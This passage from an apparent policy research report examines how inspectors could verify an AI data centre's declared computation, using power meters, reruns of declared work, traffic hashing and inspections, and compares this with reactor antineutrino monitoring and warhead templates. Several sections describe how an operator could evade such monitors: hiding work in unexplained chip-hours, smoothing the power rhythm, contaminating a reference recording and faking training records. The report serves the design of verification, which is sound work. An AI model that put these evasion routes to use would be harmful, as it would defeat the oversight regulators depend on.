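The amount of unexplained computing time affects how much an alarm matters. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre should show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. Suppose that a site with 10,000 H100s can explain 90% of its computing time in a 30-day month. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the other 10% is enough for about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's higher threshold of 10^25. The unexplained time in one month is therefore too short for a training run that reaches the threshold, but a year at the same rate would leave enough.

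### Re-running the declared work

The calculation is only as accurate as the declared number of operations, which may be false. The inspector can check that number by rerunning parts of the declared work.

1. The operator keeps the code, the data and intermediate results, such as copies of the model's weights saved during training.
2. The inspector chooses some segments of the work at random.
3. Chips that both sides trust run those segments again and compare the new results with the saved ones.

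The sample can be fairly small. If 5% of the declared segments are false and a false segment always fails the check, 60 random segments will include at least one about 95% of the time. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%.

The comparison has to allow for honest differences, because rounding errors can make the same training step produce slightly different results on different machines. For inference, Baker and colleagues list six causes of differences and a way to remove each one. For example, the operator can record the random numbers used to select the model's words. A match is not conclusive, because researchers have found ways to fake the records of a training run. The inspector would need further tests to catch fake records.

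Re-running declared work also gives the inspector a measured baseline for that work's energy use, which greatly reduces β. To show that nothing else ran, the inspector still needs to account for the remaining computing time.

Kimpson's test uses a different kind of baseline, a reference recording. The idea comes from a proposal by Scher and Thiergart, in which the inspector gets temporary access to the operator's own chips to record signatures of permitted work. Kimpson notes that Scher and Thiergart left open how often to investigate alarms and how narrowly to define each kind of work. Narrower definitions would make an alarm more informative, but more permitted work would probably fall outside them.

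### Network records, inspections and interviews

A record of the data centre's network traffic would give the inspector something to compare with the re-run work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

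If a meter raised an alarm for a particular hour, the inspector could ask for that hour's data. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would check them against the hashes and rerun the declared work to see whether it produced the same outputs. The operator could not substitute a different record after the alarm, because it would not match the hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of undeclared training from leaving the data centre unnoticed. Their device does not detect the training directly, and the approach works only if guards or inspectors ensure that the results have no other way out. The paper gives a design rather than a working system, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

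Some alarms may have simpler explanations. Inspectors could visit the site to count the chips and check that the sensor is working and on the right cable. They could also ask the staff on duty at the time what was running. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. Checking alarms this way would be slow if they were frequent, so inspectors would still need a test that produces few false alarms.

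### Protecting models and users

Measurements detailed enough to identify a workload may also expose how a company's model is built. The follow-up checks involve even more sensitive information, because the inspector's equipment needs the model's weights and code to rerun declared work, and also users' prompts if that work was inference.

Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice for the sensors. Inspectors would read the instruments on site under the operator's supervision, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions. For the re-runs, they propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and secures while the operator controls everything that leaves it. Ideally, only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would leave.

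Storing users' data for later checks costs roughly 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their data at all. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers store their own. A short storage period would limit how far back an inspector could investigate.

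The equipment could cost much more than the storage. Accurate accounting might need a sensor for every AI chip, or millions worldwide. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Cankaya aims to keep the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built one at full scale to show whether this is possible.

Confidentiality is hardest to protect when an alarm is serious. If clarification and a closer investigation do not resolve it, Baker and colleagues suggest more revealing methods, which could go as far as letting inspectors read the operator's code. They acknowledge that this would break confidentiality. An operator might refuse because it was cheating or because it had valuable secrets, so a refusal would not establish that it had cheated.

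### Whether anyone has agreed to it

As of late 2026, no government or AI company appears to have agreed to let an outside inspector meter its AI computation. Research from 2026 still treats such metering as part of a future agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, none of them in force, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work discusses what would be needed if world leaders agreed to limit AI development. These papers do not survey company commitments, so there could be a private trial that they don't mention.

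There has been some cooperation on related problems. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using security features in chips to test AI models confidentially. The pilot dealt with model safety, not the amount of computation. The power recorders that NERC has asked transmission companies to install are closer to what an inspector would need, but they are meant to protect the grid.

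The lack of tested methods may be holding agreements back. Whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes with companies, which could begin without a treaty. For physical sensors, a pilot would also provide the measurements from working data centres that researchers lack.

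## Which conditions of reactor monitoring hold for AI training and which do not

No one appears to have published a comparison of antineutrino monitoring of reactors with monitoring of AI through electrical power or current. The comparison below draws on the separate literature on each, and the verdicts in its table are this report's own.

Writers on AI governance often look to nuclear control, but usually to parts of it other than antineutrino monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the IAEA's whole system as its model, including inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and accounts of nuclear material. A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, traces the comparison to the idea that most of the risk in each field depends on one scarce resource that inspectors could track, fissile material in the nuclear case and chips in AI.

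Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies arms-control methods to finding chips in undeclared places. These methods include checking a building's design, searching for undeclared items and using satellites to watch for new construction. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor what enters and leaves a data centre. They cite the inspection rules of START, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, and think such monitoring could be ready in under two years.

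All of this suits chips, which inspectors can count, but it doesn't establish what declared chips compute. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein distinguish item accountancy from bulk accountancy. In item accountancy, inspectors count objects, such as fuel assemblies, and assume each contains a known amount of material. In bulk accountancy, they measure the material itself, as with antineutrino detection. Counting chips is a form of item accountancy, and for the equivalent of bulk accountancy, inspectors would need a power meter to measure the work the chips perform.

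| Condition | Reactor antineutrinos | AI power or current | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration yields a prediction | Simulation gives the expected count | A range of energy, or a recording of declared work | Yes, less precisely |
| The operator does not control the sensor | Detector outside the core | Meter or coil on a supply cable | Yes, with few real tests |
| The test has a stated false-alarm rate | 5% per 90-day test | 1% per five-minute window | Yes, on thin evidence |
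| An alarm starts an inquiry | Established IAEA practice for discrepancies | Proposed procedures | Yes |
| Nature fixes the conversion from activity to signal | About 10% change over a fuel cycle | Factor of about 25, or 2 if the format is known | No |
| Nobody can hide the signal | No practical shielding | Total energy is hard to hide, its rhythm is not | Partly |
| Few other sources look alike | Essentially only fission | Many ordinary loads | No |
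| The baseline changes slowly and predictably | Over months | With users, software and chips | No |
| Evidence remains afterwards | Plutonium, spent fuel and waste | Records that the operator can delete | Hardly |
| The signal is strong | A few hundred counts a day | Up to hundreds of megawatts | Better than the reactor case |
| The sensor is cheap | $1 million to $5 million | Ordinary electrical equipment | Better, unless every chip needs one |
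| The answer comes quickly | Hours for a shutdown, months for fuel | Seconds to a day for the kind of work | Better, but not for the amount of work |

### What carries over

In both cases the operator's declaration leads to a prediction that a measurement can contradict, which limits what a dishonest operator can declare. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein add that a false power figure would have to suit the amount and type of fuel removed, and might not fit if either were different. A false AI declaration also has to fit the measurements, but the fit can be much looser.

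Bernstein and colleagues stress that the safeguards agency can keep an antineutrino detector under its own control and use it to learn whether the reactor is running without relying on any declaration. A meter on a data centre's power supply could be equally independent. But physicists have detected antineutrinos at working power plants with such detectors, while the evidence for AI comes mostly from simulations and readings taken inside the chip. The exceptions are experiments that each used a coil on a single GPU.

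An inspector can state a false-alarm rate for both reactors and data centres, but the rates are not directly comparable because the tests run at different intervals. A 5% rate on a test every 90 days gives an honest reactor operator about one false alarm in five years. A 1% rate on separate five-minute windows gives an honest data centre about three a day, unless the inspector combines many windows into one decision.

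What should follow an alarm carries over with little change. Kimpson compares an alarm from the current test to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards.

### Two unknowns in one reading

The two measurements have a similar mathematical form:

antineutrino count = constant × reactor power × fuel factor

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

In both reactor monitoring and AI training, the reading depends on a product of two quantities, and the inspector may not know either one independently. A low antineutrino count can result from low reactor power or older fuel, and a high energy reading can result from many operations or from operations that each use a lot of energy.

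Changes in a reactor's fuel affect estimates of its power much less than differences in energy per operation affect estimates of training compute. At constant power, fuel changes lower the antineutrino count by about 10% over a cycle, so an inspector who knew only that the reactor used ordinary uranium fuel could still estimate its power to within roughly that margin. On an A100, one kilowatt-hour could power 1.8 × 10^17 operations at the highest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured, or 4.6 × 10^18 at the lowest. Even if the inspector has confirmed that the work used a 16-bit format, the range is 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18.

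The fuel factor also follows from the physics of the core. More than 99% of the power in a uranium-fuelled reactor comes from four isotopes, and their shares of the fissions are linked. In a simulated graphite reactor, Christensen and colleagues found that the share from plutonium-239 rises almost exactly as the share from uranium-235 falls. A single number, the burnup, therefore describes the fuel quite well, and shutdowns and other details of the power history make little difference. Using this link roughly halved the error in their estimate of the plutonium in the core.

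The influences on a chip's energy per operation have no such link. When Kimpson and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of number format, data and memory use, they got a factor of 26.5, close to the 24.8 they measured across all combinations. The influences therefore act almost independently, and knowing one gives an inspector little information about the others. The operator chooses all of them, as well as the clock speed, which the experiment could not vary. Mixing older and newer chips in one building adds another unknown, and Scher and Thiergart list it among the things that make a data centre difficult to check.

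Physicists cannot calculate the reactor's conversion perfectly, because a reactor's antineutrinos come from about 800 kinds of fission fragment, many of them poorly measured. Christensen and colleagues call the errors in current models significant and recommend calibrating detectors at reactors whose fuel is known. A careful measurement at one plant is useful at the next because a uranium-235 fission gives nearly the same antineutrinos in every reactor. However, Bernstein and colleagues note that other materials in some research reactors absorb neutrons and add noticeably to the signal.

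For chips, a calibration transfers only to others of the same model, and new software may require new measurements even then.

An AI inspector could miss a large amount of undeclared work even if the energy per declared operation were roughly as stable as the signal from reactor fuel. Suppose it varied by only 10%, from 1.10 to 1.21 picojoules. With the other A100 values unchanged, the formula for β then gives 0.43 instead of 1.16. Undeclared work equal to about 43% of the machine's capacity could still escape notice, because the overhead remains uncertain and an undeclared operation may use less than half as much energy as a declared one.

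Overhead is a weak point in the comparison. At San Onofre, physicists measured the background while the reactor was off and subtracted it. An AI inspector cannot safely do the same with overhead, because the operator controls the fans, clocks and idle states that determine it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore allow for the whole range of overheads.

Reactor physicists can separate their two unknowns within the same signal by measuring the antineutrinos' energies, but they must then divide the counts among many energy ranges. Christensen and colleagues used 31 ranges, each 0.2 MeV wide, between 1.8 and 8 MeV. Each range still had enough counts because an ideal five-tonne detector 20 m from a reactor would record about 5,000 antineutrinos a year for every megawatt of power.

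Nobody has found an equivalent in the power reading. If energy per operation and overhead could vary freely, the shape of a power trace would contain no more information about the number of operations than the total energy does. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that there are limits to how fast a real chip's power can change, so a detailed trace could narrow the estimate.

### Hiding the signal

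Christensen and colleagues report that nobody knows a practical way to block or weaken antineutrinos. A reactor operator can change the signal only by changing what happens in the core, and nobody has an ordinary commercial reason to disguise it.

For AI training, how hard the signal is to hide depends on which part of it the inspector uses. Every operation needs energy, so if the inspector meters every supply to the building, that energy has to appear in the total. Batteries can change when the building draws the energy but cannot remove it from the total, and they lose some with each cycle. Total energy use is therefore nearly as hard to hide as antineutrinos are.

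A data centre's total energy use sets only a loose bound on its computation and does not show whether that computation was training. The regular rise and fall in power draw during training is better evidence of a large synchronised job, but equipment that smooths the load for the grid can weaken or remove it. By contrast, a reactor operator cannot shield antineutrinos, and they come from the process that the inspector wants to measure.

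### Mistaking something else for it

Few other sources produce a signal like that of a running reactor. Bernstein and colleagues compare the fission antineutrinos from reactors, nuclear explosions, and spent fuel, including reprocessing waste. An explosion releases its antineutrinos within seconds, and those from spent fuel reach only about 3 MeV, compared with about 8 MeV from a reactor. A steady signal above about 3 MeV therefore points to fission in progress. False counts in a detector come mostly from cosmic rays and natural radioactivity, whose timing the reactor operator cannot control. By contrast, the loads that resemble AI training come from the data center operator's own computing jobs and equipment, and the mix of jobs keeps changing.

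A signal that a reactor with ordinary uranium fuel is running also shows that it is making plutonium, the material that worries inspectors. A signal of training computation implies less, because the computation need not produce a model and a permitted run can look the same as a forbidden one.

### A baseline that keeps changing

A power reactor's fuel changes slowly, and the inspector knows roughly when the operator will next refuel and submit a new declaration. A simulation predicts how the antineutrino count will change over the whole period between refuellings.

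Because the curve is predictable, the inspector also knows in advance when the evidence will be strongest. In Bulaevskaya and Bernstein's simulation with a false power figure, the test detected the missing plutonium 56% of the time using the first 250 days of the cycle and 73% of the time using the last 250. Detection improved because the falsely predicted curve and the true one diverge as the fuel burns.

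Declared AI work follows no such curve, because users send different requests, engineers update the software and companies replace chips. Even at the AI training site in Virginia, the load pattern changed every few days or weeks.

According to Kimpson, the underlying difficulty is general: abnormal behaviour is hard to detect when normal behaviour has no clear limits. An agreement could set limits by requiring the operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would count as abnormal. This is sensible for a site that runs a few stable services, but at a busy commercial data centre the operator might have to file new declarations so often that the inspectors could not keep up with the recordings.

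### What remains afterwards

The plutonium a reactor produces remains after the reactor stops, and inspectors can in principle weigh it, or measure the spent fuel and waste, years later. Some fission products decay slowly enough to help. After three years, about 93% of the strontium-90 remains (half-life 28.9 years), as does about 7% of the cerium-144 (half-life 285 days).

Residue from reprocessing can provide evidence against a declaration even when no inspector was present, as it did with North Korea's first declaration. According to Christensen and colleagues, the government declared a single reprocessing campaign, in 1990, but the environmental samples that the IAEA took during its first inspection, in 1992, indicated at least three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

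The samples could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated, so evidence left afterwards has limits. Measuring antineutrinos from the waste would have helped little. In the paper's most favourable case, a five-tonne detector about 25 m from waste containing the products of a whole core would record about nine antineutrinos a year from that waste. Even that calculation leaves out every background except the reactor, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

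Finished computation leaves no residue comparable to a reactor's spent fuel. The electricity has turned into heat, and the chips are ready for another job. The trained model remains, and logs and saved copies of its weights may too, but the operator can delete or move them. An inspector can work out the number of weights from the model's size, but not how much computation went into adjusting them. If the operator has kept complete records, an inspector can rerun parts of the work, but this check depends on what the operator chose to keep.

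Continuous measurement is more important for AI training than for reactors, because an inspector who arrives late at a reactor can still learn something from the fuel, while no later reading can recover what chips did when their power meter was disconnected. Continuous measurement still helps at reactors. For the core that North Korea may have replaced in 1989, Christensen and colleagues calculated that the plutonium estimate would have an error of 6.7 kg from burnup measurements alone, and 2.1 kg if a detector had also tracked the reactor's power from the start.

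Many nuclear comparisons focus on chips because they are a lasting stock, but chips are more like the reactor than the plutonium. Tracking them shows who could have trained a large model, and where, but not whether anyone did.

### Where AI monitoring does better

An AI inspector has a far stronger signal than a reactor inspector. At San Onofre, nearly 10^22 antineutrinos a day crossed each square metre at the detector, but the detector counted only 459 a day. It takes months to count enough to see a small change in the fuel. A power meter measures a load of megawatts directly. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, ordinary inference produced fluctuations with about 10,000 times the spectral power of the meter's assumed noise, within the frequency range they searched. A more sensitive meter would therefore hardly help. The difficulty is working out what caused the fluctuations.

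The equipment should also be much cheaper than an antineutrino detector, because Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest passive meter is enough to detect large training runs. The saving would shrink if every chip needed its own sensor, and securing the sensors against tampering might cost more than the sensors themselves.

Monitoring AI training also has the advantage of speed, provided the comparison is between similar questions. Antineutrino monitoring can be reasonably fast at telling whether a reactor is running, and SONGS1 detected a shutdown in about five hours. The coil on a GPU detected hidden training after a median of 3.0 seconds, and the simulated facility meter could detect it within about ten minutes if nobody disguised the run.

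The advantage disappears when the inspector needs to estimate an amount, because measuring for longer can improve an estimate of reactor fuel but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in a chip's energy per operation.

The monitor is easier to test for AI training than for reactors. An inspector can ask the operator to run some training openly and see whether the alarm goes off. The inspector can also rerun a piece of declared work on another machine, which lowers β from 1.16 to 0.34 if the clock speed is also known. Reactor operators are unlikely to load the wrong fuel to test a detector, and repeating a fuel cycle takes more than a year.

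Undeclared computation adds to the building's energy use only when it runs in addition to the declared work. In that case the AI inspector has an advantage over the reactor inspector, because someone who swaps reactor fuel can keep the plant running at its declared power.

Even the reactor method, used alone at a large power reactor, falls far short of the IAEA's goal of detecting 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days. The 73 kg in Bulaevskaya and Bernstein's main result is about a third of the plutonium-239 in the declared core at the start of the cycle.

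By coincidence, a β of 0.34 also leaves about a third of a machine's capacity unaccounted for. The two fractions measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more useful. But an AI sensor that gave only a rough limit would, like the antineutrino detector, be one instrument among several.

### Warhead templates as a rival comparison

Kimpson compares the reference recording of declared AI work to a template in warhead verification. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain why inspectors might need such templates. Existing US–Russian agreements count warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. If a future treaty limited the total number of warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an individual object was a real warhead without learning secrets about its design.

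*The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two ways to verify a nuclear warhead. The template approach records a fingerprint of a reference warhead, usually from its gamma rays, and compares other objects with it. The attribute approach tests whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium.

The template and attribute approaches both have counterparts in the current measurements. Kimpson's test works like a template. The classifiers that detect general marks of training are closer to the attribute approach, and they have a similar weakness, because other workloads can share those marks. Yan and Glaser want attributes that objects other than warheads would not all share, but one published classifier flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally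 consider templates more robust against cheating. Kimpson's results suggest the same, but they come from one GPU and one small model.

The template comparison holds best for the source of the baseline. Yan and Glaser call the authenticity of the reference item the most fundamental challenge. If the reference is a fake, other fakes will match it. Even a small amount of hidden training in a reference recording can cause the same failure. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero. Those 18 windows total 90 seconds in about half an hour of recording, so inspectors would have to witness the whole session.

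For warheads, Yan and Glaser describe a partial solution. Inspectors could choose the reference, sometimes called the "golden warhead", at random from the weapons a state has deployed on its missiles. A state would take a considerable risk by putting fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence. Random choice gives an AI inspector less assurance, because an operator can change what a GPU is doing within seconds, even as a recording begins.

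Warhead inspections and AI monitoring both have to protect confidential information. A warhead's fingerprint contains classified design information, so the instruments use an information barrier, which hides the measurement and may show the inspector only a yes or no. A detailed recording of a GPU's current could likewise expose a company's model. Weapons laboratories have spent decades building and testing such barriers, but this work has barely begun for AI sensors.

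The comparison fits less well when the recordings have to stay in use. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a programme with many items of the same type. A type of warhead is a fixed design, and in one blind experiment an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. An AI operator, however, may add or change workloads every week, and even an unchanged workload can look different from one day to the next.

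A warhead inspection also checks one object at one time, and a match confirms that the object is what the state declared. The AI monitor has to establish that nothing but the declared training is running, every second for months. It has far more chances to raise a false alarm and has to allow for far more legitimate variation.

Templates are therefore the better comparison for the current test, at least in how it obtains and protects its baseline. The reactor comparison suits the power measurements better, because with those the inspector tries to convert a physical reading into a quantity.

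The two comparisons also overlap, because the most reliable version of Bulaevskaya and Bernstein's reactor test uses a template measured in an earlier fuel cycle, and inspectors must know "by other means" that this cycle was normal. They can know this at a reactor because they already count the fuel, seal the vessel and watch it with cameras. Nobody has yet demonstrated an equivalent for recordings of AI work.
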